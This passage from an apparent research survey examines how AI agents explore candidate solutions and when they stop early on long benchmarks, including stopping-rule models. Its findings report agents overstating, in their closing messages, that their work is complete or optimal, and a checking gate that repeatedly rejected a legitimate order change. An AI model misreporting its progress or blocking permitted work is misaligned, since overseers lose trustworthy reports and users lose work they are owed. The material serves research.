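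Judges may be responding to the agent's closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that they treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent has finished the job. But an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded will also write a confident message.

The customer-service study also tested gates, which check a proposed change before the agent makes it. The gates could send the change back for correction or end the episode, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one case, the gate's checking model rejected a legitimate order change five times because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was in the record at character 950, but the gate's software had cut each message to 800 characters. The gate had a low a in the formula. A check that rejects correct work can leave the user with nothing, even if it lets few wrong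 candidates through.

### Wrong results and inferior results

An agent that accepts its first passing candidate may submit a wrong result, such as a duplicate finder that skips half the records, or a correct but inferior one, such as a duplicate finder that takes 92 milliseconds when 11 is possible. The formula covers only wrong results. The harm from an inferior result depends on how much the quality of correct candidates varies, and even a perfect pass-or-fail check would not reveal it.

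Bug fixes that pass their tests often differ little in speed. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared passing patches written by four models and the original developers for 262 software issues. The patches differed measurably in running speed in at most 42% of cases. In the rest, taking the first correct patch made no measurable difference to speed. But ranking the models by the speed of their patches nearly reversed their ranking by the number of issues fixed, so a model that fixes more issues may not write faster code.

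The two harms need different remedies. If the candidate may be wrong, the agent needs a check that a wrong candidate would probably fail. If it is correct but may be inferior, the agent needs another candidate and a way to compare the two. Rerunning the duplicate finder's tests would not reveal the faster method, and writing a faster version would not reveal that the program skips records.

Searching for a better candidate can also increase the risk of submitting a wrong one. Suppose the agent writes many duplicate finders and submits the fastest that passes. A hash-table version that skips half the records might take 6 milliseconds, while the correct version takes 11. Iyengar shows that as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the top-scoring one is correct approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores. If the fastest programs are fast because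 they leave out work, a longer search makes a wrong submission more likely.

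## How few different ideas agents try

An agent can write fifty candidates that all use the same idea, such as pairwise comparison in the duplicate-finder example. To judge how widely an agent has searched, researchers have to count different ideas as well as attempts.

### Refining an idea and trying another

An agent tries a new idea when it changes its approach, rather than refining the details of the one it has. The boundary between refinements and new ideas is partly a matter of judgment, and researchers have drawn it in several ways.

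One way to measure how much an agent's ideas vary is to have a judge score them. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) scored agents' attempts in machine-learning competitions from 0 to 4 by how much each differed from earlier attempts in the same run. Adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training, is routine and scores 0, while switching from a single model to a combination of several scores higher. Three people scored 300 attempts, and GPT-5's scores for the same attempts correlated with theirs at 0.73. Novelty fell over the course of a run while performance rose, for both agents and human competitors. A sensible searcher explores first and refines later, so a decline in new ideas is not in itself a fault. It becomes a problem when the searcher starts refining too early or never returns to exploring.

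Another method is to map candidates so that similar approaches are close together. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) first rewrote each candidate as a description of what it does, so that an LLM couldn't simply match coding styles. They then showed the LLM three candidates at a time, asked which of two took an approach more like the third, and used the answers to build the map. It matched 85% of the comparisons they had held back to test it, against 50% for guessing. Candidates from a single run mostly stayed in one region, which Cai and colleagues call an *idea basin*. On one programming-contest task, eight runs of the same agent, using GPT-5.6-terra and the same starting point, ended up in five different basins, with best scores from 68.3 to 100.0. The weaker runs therefore missed ideas that the model was able to produce.

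An easier measure is the size of each edit. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash began a contest task with edits of around 100 lines, but was changing only a few lines at a time by the time it had spent four dollars. Edit size is an imperfect guide to new ideas, because switching to a hash table might take three lines and tidying a loop might take thirty.

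### Search tasks with built-in traps

On a real task, nobody may know how good the best missed idea was, so JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three artificial tasks whose best solutions they knew. The agent is instructed to get the highest score it can with a fixed number of queries. It learns the score of each query and keeps the best one. Each task contains a trap, a mediocre solution that is easy to find early.

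In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. It queries one number at a time and receives the height of the curve at that point. The main test curve has seven hills no higher than 5 and one narrow peak of height 20. The peak rises above the other hills only on a strip about a quarter of a unit wide, so an agent that keeps climbing the first hill it finds will probably miss it.

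In TreeSearch, the agent explores a tree of 772 nodes with hidden values and can query only the neighbours of nodes it already knows. Three of the six branches at the root are traps. Values in a trap start at 2 and rise by 1 per step for six steps, then by 1 only every fourth step, along a chain of about 40 nodes that ends at about 16. Values in a good branch start at 1, rise by 4 per step and end at 45. The second node is worth 5 in a good branch and 3 in a trap, but an agent has to try both kinds of branch to see the difference.

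In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions the setting satisfies. Eighty of these are copies of one condition that requires four particular variables to be set correctly at once. Setting only three of them correctly adds nothing to the score, so changing one variable at a time usually gives no hint. An agent that never satisfies this condition can't score above 40 out of 120, even though a random setting satisfies it one time in 16.

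For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a simple program of only a few lines for each task. The HillSearch program uses 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole interval and the rest near the best point so far. With 48 queries, it tests about one point per quarter unit, which is usually enough to find the peak. The TreeSearch program picks nodes at random, with a higher chance for those whose parent scored well. The MaxSatSearch program tries random settings for half its budget, then changes one variable at a time in the best one.

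With 48 queries, none of the ten model configurations matched the simple program on any of the three main tests. The scores below are averages, as a share of the maximum possible:

| Searcher | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| gpt-5-nano | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
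| gpt-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| gpt-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

A larger budget helped some models more than others. When the TreeSearch budget rose from 36 to 60 queries, Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.71 to 0.72 and gpt-5 from 0.58 to 0.77. The simple program had reached 0.94 with 36 queries.

In one failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B spread its first six queries across the interval and made the other 42 near hills it had already found. In TreeSearch, it followed almost every branch it entered to the end. In MaxSatSearch, it often changed only one variable at a time, and in some runs it found a high-scoring setting and then kept submitting it.

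JafariRaviz and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to split the query budget into separate runs, such as four runs of 12 queries instead of one run of 48, and keep the best result. This can't help an ideal searcher, which could make all the same queries in a single run. Yet with four runs, gpt-5's score on TreeSearch rose from 0.63 to 0.94, and with three runs, Qwen2.5-7B's score on HillSearch rose from 0.33 to 0.74. On MaxSatSearch, however, gpt-5's score fell slightly with four runs, from 0.78 to 0.76.

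Splitting can help when a run makes poor use of its later queries. Let q(x) be the chance that a run with budget x succeeds. Splitting the budget into p runs is better when

1 − (1 − q(x/p))ᵖ > q(x)

Suppose q(x) grows with the square root of the budget, so a run with four times the budget is only twice as likely to succeed. If one full run has a 10% chance of success, a run with a quarter of the budget has a 5% chance, and the chance that at least one of four such runs succeeds is about 18.5%.

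The second remedy, which they tested on Qwen2.5-7B, replaced the agent's history with a summary at regular intervals. The HillSearch summary listed the points already tried and the gaps between them, and included a question about whether the search was stuck near a local peak. With six summaries, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. Listing the gaps also helped the model explore, so the shorter history may not explain the whole gain. On 50 other HillSearch curves, the best result from either remedy was 0.37, compared with 0.23 for ordinary runs and 0.75 for the simple program.

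These tasks are designed so that settling early scores badly, and the simple programs are well suited to them. On a curve with one broad hill, spending 80% of the queries on scattered points would be wasteful. The gpt-5 runs also used minimal reasoning effort. On another version of MaxSatSearch, with 36 queries, gpt-5 scored 0.83 and the simple program 0.74. The experiment is good evidence that these models can stay in a trap when they have queries left, but it can't show how often real tasks contain traps.

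### Choosing between two peers

An agent may explore too little because it can't think of an alternative or doesn't test one it knows about. The delegation experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* isolates the second failure, since the prompt names both peers the agent can delegate to. Peer A answers arithmetic questions correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50% of the time. Before each of the 50 rounds, the agent reads both peers' records and a reminder that a peer with few attempts may be underexplored.

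Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did 30 runs. All three often settled on one peer, sometimes the worse one, though GPT-5 spread its choices somewhat more. The loss was small in this version, because 50 rounds with the worse peer yield only about five fewer correct answers than 50 with the better one. But Qwen2.5-7B also gave nearly all its questions to peer A in many runs where A was right only 10% of the time.

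The standard algorithm in the comparison, the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its success rate so far plus a bonus that is larger for options it has tried less. In this experiment the score was

success rate + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has chosen that peer. Suppose the better peer gets its only question wrong, while the worse one gets two of its four right. An agent that compares success rates sees 0% against 50% and may never try the better peer again. Under UCB, the better peer scores 1.27 and the worse one 1.13, so the better peer gets another question.

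A follow-up with Qwen2.5-7B tested whether the model could use this rule. The peers were now right 60% and 40% of the time, and a run counted as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. The model locked in during 50% of ordinary runs, 23.3% of runs with the UCB formula in the prompt, and none of the runs where a calculator supplied the scores. It could act on scores showing which peer was worth exploring, but it didn't reliably work them out itself.

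### Setting up a fast server

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) found similarly narrow searches in an engineering task. Each agent got a language model, one graphics processor and two hours to build a server that answers requests as fast as possible. It could use any software and was instructed to keep improving the server until time ran out. Fifteen agent configurations, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, completed 180 runs.

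In 169 of the runs, the final server used vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. One used the rival program SGLang, and none used TensorRT-LLM, although the prompt mentioned it. The agents also tried few configurations of vLLM, which has many settings that affect speed. The median run tried one set of non-default settings in two hours, 31% of runs tried none, and only 2% tried three or more. The median run restarted its server once, and 81% of restarts kept the same settings, so most were done to recover from a crash rather than to compare settings. Once a server worked, agents typically spent the remaining time validating, repairing or rerunning it.

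The agents knew about other options but rarely ran controlled tests of them. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, came up in the transcripts of 96% of the runs. Speculation, in which the server drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them, came up in 84%.

Simple automated searches did better than the agents in the same two hours. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, built servers that were on average 8.08 times as fast as a basic version. Random search reached 10.20 times and SMAC, a standard optimisation tool, reached 11.53 times. Both searches adjusted only the settings of vLLM, which nearly all the agents had also chosen. The agents fell short in this comparison mainly because they tried too few candidates of any kind. New approaches mattered more when the server had to handle many requests at once. Automated search then reached 46.7 times the basic speed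 with vLLM alone, and 89.0 times when it could also use other serving programs.

Part of the gap came from agents losing good work. A run that ended without a valid server counted as no improvement, and 63 of the 180 runs failed in some way. Counting the best valid server from any point in each run would raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 3.89 to 7.77. More time didn't help much. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.37 with two hours and 3.24 with eight, partly because longer runs failed more often.

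A more structured prompt told agents to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, log each result and keep the last 15 minutes for validation. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 2.25 to 8.61, and its valid runs rose from 5 of 12 to 11 of 12. The score was still below that of automated search, so the added discipline prevented many failed runs but did not make the agent's search broad enough.

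### Designing robots

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) recorded every step of agents' searches in a physical design task. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol designed small robots from standard parts to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope. An agent had 30 simulations to find a design that passed. If none passed, it got 30 more and could add a custom 3D-printed part.

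Nehme and colleagues found that agents changed concept in only 4% of steps. They counted a step as a change of concept if the new design replaced at least a third of the parts and an image-recognition model also measured a clear difference in appearance. An agent's first design contained a median of 50% to 69% of the parts in its final passing design, depending on the difficulty level. Runs that never passed changed concept in 4.7% of their steps and spent a median of 33 simulations without improving.

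New ideas raised progress more than refinements did, but agents rarely tried them. Nehme and colleagues grouped the designs into idea basins in three ways, by looks and parts, by parts alone and by function. On average, a step into a new basin raised the best progress so far 3.1 to 3.8 times as much as a step within the same basin, depending on the grouping. About 6% of the first ten steps entered a new basin, compared with under 2% between simulations 21 and 30. The share rose to about 5% when the printed part became available. Agents tended to change machines when the rules changed, even though a new idea also helped after a run had stalled, raising progress about four times as much as a refinement.

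Despite that average, only 11.5% of large changes improved on the best result, compared with 7.2% of small ones. The agents also chose when to switch, perhaps when they had a promising idea in mind, so forcing them to switch more often might help less.

The comparison between agents points the other way:

| Agent | Ideas tried before first pass | Runs that passed with the first idea | New ideas that beat the run's best | Tasks passed |
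|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.5 | 57% | 43% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 53% | 15% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9 | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.2 | 25% | 15% | 53% |

The strongest agent explored least. Nehme and colleagues suggest that its engineering knowledge let it start closer to a working design. An agent that passes early has no reason to try more ideas, so these figures don't show that exploration does harm. But a fairer test, on tasks that some runs passed and others failed, found no benefit either. The number of basins a run visited in its first ten simulations didn't predict whether it would pass.

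The quality of the ideas may explain both results. None of the 22 failed runs entered a basin where any agent had passed the same task. They needed a different idea, but a second wrong one would not have helped. The successful runs are also poor examples of premature commitment, because this part of the benchmark required only a robot that crosses the obstacle.

### Whether newer models explore more

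In all of these studies, agents spent most of their effort close to an early choice. How much they lost depended on how good that choice was likely to be. In HillSearch the peak could be anywhere, so prior knowledge helps little and a searcher has to sample widely. Knowledge is much more useful in robot design, where an experienced engineer can rule out most machines before building one. Trying few ideas is therefore stronger evidence of a problem when the agent has little basis for its first guess, or when testing another option takes little effort.

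There is some evidence that stronger models explore better. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) found that exploration ability rose with language understanding and reasoning ability. *Re-Search* (2026) tested models in a questioning game about research papers. DeepSeek and Qwen models kept refining a few lines of questioning, even after the answer was "no", while GPT-OSS opened new lines too often. Stronger models balanced the two better, following up promising answers while also opening new lines.

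But agents can explore better without exploring more, and newer models still try few different ideas. GPT-5.6-terra settled into basins of similar ideas, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded while trying few ideas. In the unfamiliar games of *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), people varied their strategies between attempts more than agents did, and agents more often reused what had worked before. No study here tested several generations of models on the same tasks, so the trend remains uncertain.

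The best amount of exploration depends on the model and task. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) varied how often a system built on programs from its full history instead of its current best ones, and no setting was best across all models and tasks. On circle packing, GPT-OSS-20B did well at every setting, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B gave the most erratic results. Exploration uses up budget on weaker candidates, and a model that rarely produces good ideas gains less from it.

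## When agents stop, and what the stop follows

Many agents end their own runs with much of the budget left. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 2,200 recorded runs and found that agents usually stopped soon after submitting work, and that this work had usually not improved their score.

### The recorded runs

The runs come from two benchmarks that give agents hours to work and score the result on a scale, with no single pass mark. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, collected 36 research and engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Each task starts with a program that works but performs poorly, and the agent has to improve it. A human-written reference solution, which the agent never sees, sets the scale. On speed tasks, the score is

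½ × log(starting time / agent's time) / log(starting time / reference time)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, so matching the reference earns 0.5. One two-hour task is to speed up attention, a calculation at the core of language models. The starting program takes about 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds in 44 rounds of changes over about 40 minutes, which the formula scores at 0.93. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and stopped soon afterwards, with little progress.

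Zheng and colleagues ran seven models, five of them not in the original AutoLab tests, on these tasks. They ran each model three times per task in the same harness and kept the 665 of 756 runs that had complete records. The agents saved snapshots of their code as they worked, and the researchers ran the official grader on every snapshot. During a run, an agent could measure its progress only with a local evaluation script.

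The other benchmark, FrontierSWE, has 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit. The tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in another language and training a weather-forecasting model, according to *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a summary page from the research group Epoch AI. Zheng and colleagues used 1,517 public runs of nine models. Only 724 of these have complete grade records, and most of the FrontierSWE results below use that subset.

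On both benchmarks, a run's score is the score of its best submission so far, so an agent can't lower it by continuing to work. Scores here are out of 100.

### How early runs end

On AutoLab, the agent chose to stop in 66% of runs, after a median of 32% of the time budget, or about 38 minutes of a two-hour task. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, after a median of 53% of the allowed time. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but nearly all of the early endings came shortly after a submission, which suggests that the agent considered itself finished.

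The models differed widely. On FrontierSWE, the share of runs that ended early ranged from 38% for one model to 100% for another. The AutoLab figures were:

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median budget used | Points gained per budget allotted | Points gained per budget worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
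| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

The last two columns show points gained after the first 5% of the budget. GPT-5.5 gained the least for the time it was allotted, but the second most for the time it spent working. Measuring by time spent working favors models that stop early, because the first hours of a run are usually the most productive. But between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs of every model were still going, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained points fastest and GPT-5.5 third fastest. Their low totals therefore came partly from stopping early.

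Early stopping also changes what a graph of average score against time shows. A finished run gains nothing more, so the average rate of gain is the share of runs still working times the rate at which those runs improve. Between an early part of the budget (10% to 35%) and a late part (60% to 100%), the average rate on AutoLab fell from 79.7 points per budget to 9.1, while the share of runs still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44. On a logarithmic scale, runs ending accounted for

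ln(0.81 / 0.44) / ln(79.7 / 9.1) ≈ 28%

of the slowdown. The rest came from slower progress in the runs that continued.

When AutoLab agents stopped, they claimed in 87% of their closing messages that the work was complete, and in 26% that it had reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. They mentioned the time in only 3% of these messages and checked the clock in only 10% of runs. About 11% of the self-stops happened without a real decision to stop, because the agent announced a next step and ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there.

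Agents can also fail by not submitting in time. In the original AutoLab tests, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus often used up the whole budget without submitting anything. On GPU tasks, DeepSeek took fewer than ten actions in 9 of its 12 runs before time ran out, because it spent so long reasoning at each step.

### Comparing runs of the same model on the same task

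Unused budget alone doesn't show that an agent stopped too soon. Checking whether high-scoring runs stop earlier than low-scoring ones isn't enough either, because an easy task could produce both a high score and a short run.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by comparing runs that were otherwise alike. They divided each budget into steps of 2.5%, which is three minutes of a two-hour task and 30 minutes on FrontierSWE, and grouped the runs into cells by model, task and step. Runs in the same cell differ only in how their work has gone so far, for example in their current score or the time since they last improved it. The researchers then tested whether these differences predicted which run would stop next.

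At first, stopping seemed to follow success. Within a cell, the run that had improved more recently was more likely to stop. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of stopping by about 0.59 on AutoLab and 0.65 on FrontierSWE. This is consistent with agents stopping once they were satisfied with a result.

An agent can't improve its score without submitting something, so a recent improvement is also a recent submission. When Zheng and colleagues accounted for the time since the last submission of any kind, recent improvement no longer predicted stopping, but recent submission did. The current score didn't predict stopping either. A run with a score 10 points higher was no more likely to stop at the next step on AutoLab, and 0.06 percentage points less likely on FrontierSWE, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

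Agents also usually stopped after a submission that did not set a new best score. The last submission before a stop set a new best 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for earlier submissions in the same runs. AutoLab agents stopped soon after 6.2% of the submissions that set a new best and 15.6% of those that repeated the previous score.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a new best score usually triggers the stop, but weaker evidence that submitting causes it. An agent may decide to finish first, then tidy its files and save them one last time. Some of the data fit this explanation. On AutoLab, the link between recent improvement and stopping disappeared when the analysis ignored the last five minutes. Snapshots labelled as final or wrap-up work preceded a stop 31% of the time, compared with 5% for other snapshots.

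There are also some signs of satisficing. On FrontierSWE, passing the median final score of other models raised the chance that an agent would stop immediately after that submission by 7.2 percentage points. The agent could not see that median, but it may often coincide with a natural milestone, such as the first version in which everything works. Passing the 75th percentile had no detectable effect, and on AutoLab the effect of passing the median was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate comparison of what happened after each AutoLab submission, agents were 1.3 percentage points more likely to stop for every 10 points their earlier score was higher. The level of the score may therefore influence stopping, but much less than one would expect if agents searched until they reached a target.

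To estimate how much the stopped runs might have gained by continuing, Zheng and colleagues compared each one with runs of the same model on the same task that were still working and within 5 points of it when it stopped. By the deadline, the continuing runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. When the runs also had to match in recent progress and time since their last improvement, the gain on AutoLab was 8.4 points, though with a wide margin of error.

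The agents that continued may have done so because they still had a promising idea, which the agents that stopped may have lacked. The matched gains are therefore probably a better guide to what the model could achieve on the task than to what a particular run would have gained if forced to continue. The closing messages give some indication of whether a run could have gained more. Of the runs that claimed to have reached an optimum or a limit, 24% were overtaken by another run, compared with 46% of the runs that only claimed to be complete.

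### What predicts further improvement

Early stopping usually ends neural network training after a set time without improvement, called the patience. A harness could apply the same rule to an agent. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a dry spell, a period without a new best score, is a good sign that a run has little left to gain. They compared this signal with headroom, which they measured against the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task.

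The two signals predict different things. The longer an agent has gone without a new best, the less likely it is to find one in the next step. Each doubling of that stretch multiplied the odds by 0.74 on FrontierSWE and by 0.92 on AutoLab, though the AutoLab effect was too weak to be certain. The length of the stretch had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement.

Headroom predicted the size of a run's next improvement. When a run was 10 points behind others in its cell, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. Over the next 10% of the budget, it gained 2.4 and 3.0 more points than the others, respectively. A patience rule would have treated two GLM-5.2 runs on one AutoLab task the same, because each had gone about 10% of the budget without improving, but the run at 65 points later gained 22.7 points and the run at 91 gained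 1.0.

Part of this is expected, because a run at 91 can't gain 22.7 points on a scale that ends at 100, and a run that has barely scored can gain many points at once when its program first works. Among runs with at least 5 points, the effect on later gains was about half as large. It was still present among runs between 5 points and the reference level, so the ends of the scale don't explain all of it.

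### A stopping rule based on headroom

Zheng and colleagues turned these findings into a mathematical model. The reservation-value rule compares the expected gain from another attempt with its cost, and their model extends this rule to runs whose prospects change as they proceed.

The run moves through steps k = 0, 1, …, K. At step k, its best score is Bₖ, the time since it last improved is xₖ, and its headroom is gₖ = R − Bₖ, where R is the reference level. In each step, a new best arrives with probability πₖ(xₖ). If it arrives, it raises the score by μ(gₖ) on average. Each step costs c, in points. A run that stops at step k is worth Bₖ − ck, so the expected gain from exactly one more step is

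Dₖ = πₖ(xₖ) μ(gₖ) − c

The model rests on two assumptions. First, the chance of a new best depends only on the elapsed time and the length of the dry spell, and never rises as either grows. Second, the expected size of an improvement depends only on headroom, and never falls as headroom grows. Both assumptions roughly match the measurements, in which a run's score had no clear link to its chance of a new best.

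The decision then depends on two levels of headroom. The lower level, Lₖ, is the most headroom at which another step would not be worth its cost even if the run had just improved, so that πₖ(0) μ(g) ≤ c. The upper level, Uₖ(xₖ), is the most headroom at which another step would not be worth its cost given the run's actual dry spell, so that πₖ(xₖ) μ(g) ≤ c. Proposition 1 states that:

- if gₖ is above Uₖ(xₖ), continuing is better than stopping;
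- if gₖ is at or below Lₖ, stopping is optimal, however recently the run improved;
- if dry spells don't affect the chance of a new best, the two levels are equal, and the best rule is to stop as soon as headroom falls to that level.

Suppose that an improvement closes half the headroom on average and each step carries a 1-point penalty. The chance of a new best is 20% just after an improvement and 10% after a long dry spell. The lower level is 10 points of headroom, where a step just after an improvement gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on average. The upper level is 20 points, where a step after a long dry spell gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average. A run 5 points below the reference should stop even if it has just improved. A run 30 points below should continue even after a long dry spell, since another step gains 1.5 points on average. Between 10 and 20 points, the length of the dry spell can change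 the decision.

The first part of the proposition is true because the agent could take one more step and then stop, which gains Dₖ on average. The second part is true because a run's prospects are never better than just after an improvement. Its best score can't fall, so its headroom can't grow, and the chance of a new best can't rise above πₖ(0). So if one more step isn't worth taking just after an improvement, no later step will be either.

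Dry spells matter more when the two levels are further apart. If the chance of improvement fell to almost nothing after a short dry spell, the levels would be far apart and patience would be a sensible rule. In the recorded runs, considering the dry spell would have changed the decision at about 20% of steps on AutoLab and 28% on FrontierSWE. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the decision should usually be based on headroom, which is reasonable for these two benchmarks but doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

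### Testing other stopping rules on recorded runs

With a grade for each intermediate submission, the researchers could calculate what a different stopping rule would have scored. To end a run early, they took its best score up to that point. To restart it, they switched to another recorded run of the same model on the same task. They did this for 185 combinations of model and task on AutoLab and 143 on FrontierSWE, each with at least three usable runs. The differences in score were:

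| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits, keep the best result | One run with the same allotted budget | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Restart when the agent quits, keep the best result | Best of two shorter runs with the same working time | +0.8 | +9.6 |
| Restart after a quit or a dry spell of 20% of the budget | Restart only after a quit | −4.6 | −11.5 |
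| Restart when the agent quits, submit the last attempt | One run with the same allotted budget | −7.7 | −8.6 |
| Headroom controller | Best tuned baseline at half a budget of working time | +5.9 | +5.4 |

Restarting after a quit helped because it used time the agent would otherwise have left unused. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which left the most time unused, gained 13.4 and 7.3 points on AutoLab. Restarting had no clear advantage on AutoLab over two shorter runs with the same total working time. The gain there therefore seems to come from the extra work, and a harness could probably produce it in other ways.

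Restarting a run after 5% or 30% of the budget without improvement scored no better than the tuned baselines at equal working time. Stopping a working run after 10% of the budget and giving its time to a new run lowered scores by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE. Even after 30% of the budget without improvement, continuing an AutoLab run scored 6.2 points higher than restarting.

This seems to conflict with the HillSearch and TreeSearch experiments, where splitting the budget into several short runs raised scores. The results probably differ because restarting discards more work in some tasks than in others. Restarting HillSearch loses only a list of queried points, while restarting a rewrite of git loses hours of working code. Two half-length runs beat one full run by 2.5 points on AutoLab but lost to it by 7.3 on FrontierSWE, where the tasks are longer.

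The headroom controller applies the stopping model. At every 2.5% of the budget, it calculates the run's headroom and looks up how much other models' runs gained over the next 10% of the budget from a similar headroom and elapsed time. It ends the run if the expected gain per unit of time is below a set threshold. If the agent quits by itself, the controller starts a new run with the remaining budget.

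The controller scored 69.2 points on AutoLab with an average working time of half the budget, while the tuned baselines needed about three quarters of the budget to reach 68.9. When the controller used dry spells instead of headroom, it beat the baselines by only 2.6 points on AutoLab and 1.2 on FrontierSWE. Using both signals improved on the headroom version by at most half a point.

The controller needs other models' scores on the same task, which are available on a benchmark but usually not when a user brings a new problem. Zheng and colleagues also tried a version that measures headroom from the maximum possible score and takes expected gains from other tasks. It gained 2.4 points on AutoLab but had no clear benefit on FrontierSWE, where most scores are far below the maximum.

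It also mainly helps agents that work too long. On AutoLab it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 14.2 points, by ending runs that were no longer productive and using the time elsewhere. It changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by between −0.1 and +1.7 points. Restarting after a quit helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the two models that stopped earliest, much more.

All of these results come from old runs, and no agent worked under the new rules. The calculation assumes that an agent restarted with 40% of the budget would behave as it did with the full budget. That is plausible because agents rarely check the time, but the researchers couldn't test it. They also had no recordings of agents that tried to stop and were told to continue, so they couldn't compare restarting with a stop hook.

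Most combinations of model and task had only three to five runs, and a calculation ended when it ran out of runs. For restarts after a quit, this left budget unused 18% of the time on AutoLab and 31% on FrontierSWE, so the gain from restarting may be larger than reported. But the calculation also used official grades to pick the best result. A harness that relies on a weaker check may pick a false pass and lose part of the gain.

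### Stopping early in AI research

Agents also leave time unused when the task is to train a model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on a test, such as a set of maths problems. Most agents finished well before the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. The researchers also tried a 20-hour limit, but abandoned it because agents often stopped before ten hours.

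Longer runs generally scored higher within the same harness, but this is only a correlation and there were exceptions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 points and about four hours per run at medium reasoning effort, but 17.2 points and five and a half hours at high effort. Claude Opus 4.5 improved little after five hours, even when it had more time.

Operators sometimes deal with early stopping manually. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, quote a PostTrainBench leaderboard note that someone prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. A score obtained this way reflects the person's prompting as well as the model's performance.

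Kirgis and colleagues ran two case studies on research with no score to optimise. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of model usage and access to graphics processors to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

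Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. The one studying personality traits had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all on the first day after small tests. It then settled on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. It never revised that approach, although about 110 hours remained before the original deadline.

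Neither agent stopped because a check had passed. A separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One agent declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

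It isn't clear that more time would have helped. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents would have written longer papers with the same central weaknesses, because they rarely went back to look for a new idea. On that view, the main mistake was settling on an approach in the first day or two, and the unused hours at the end made little difference. Two projects are too few to show how common this is, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

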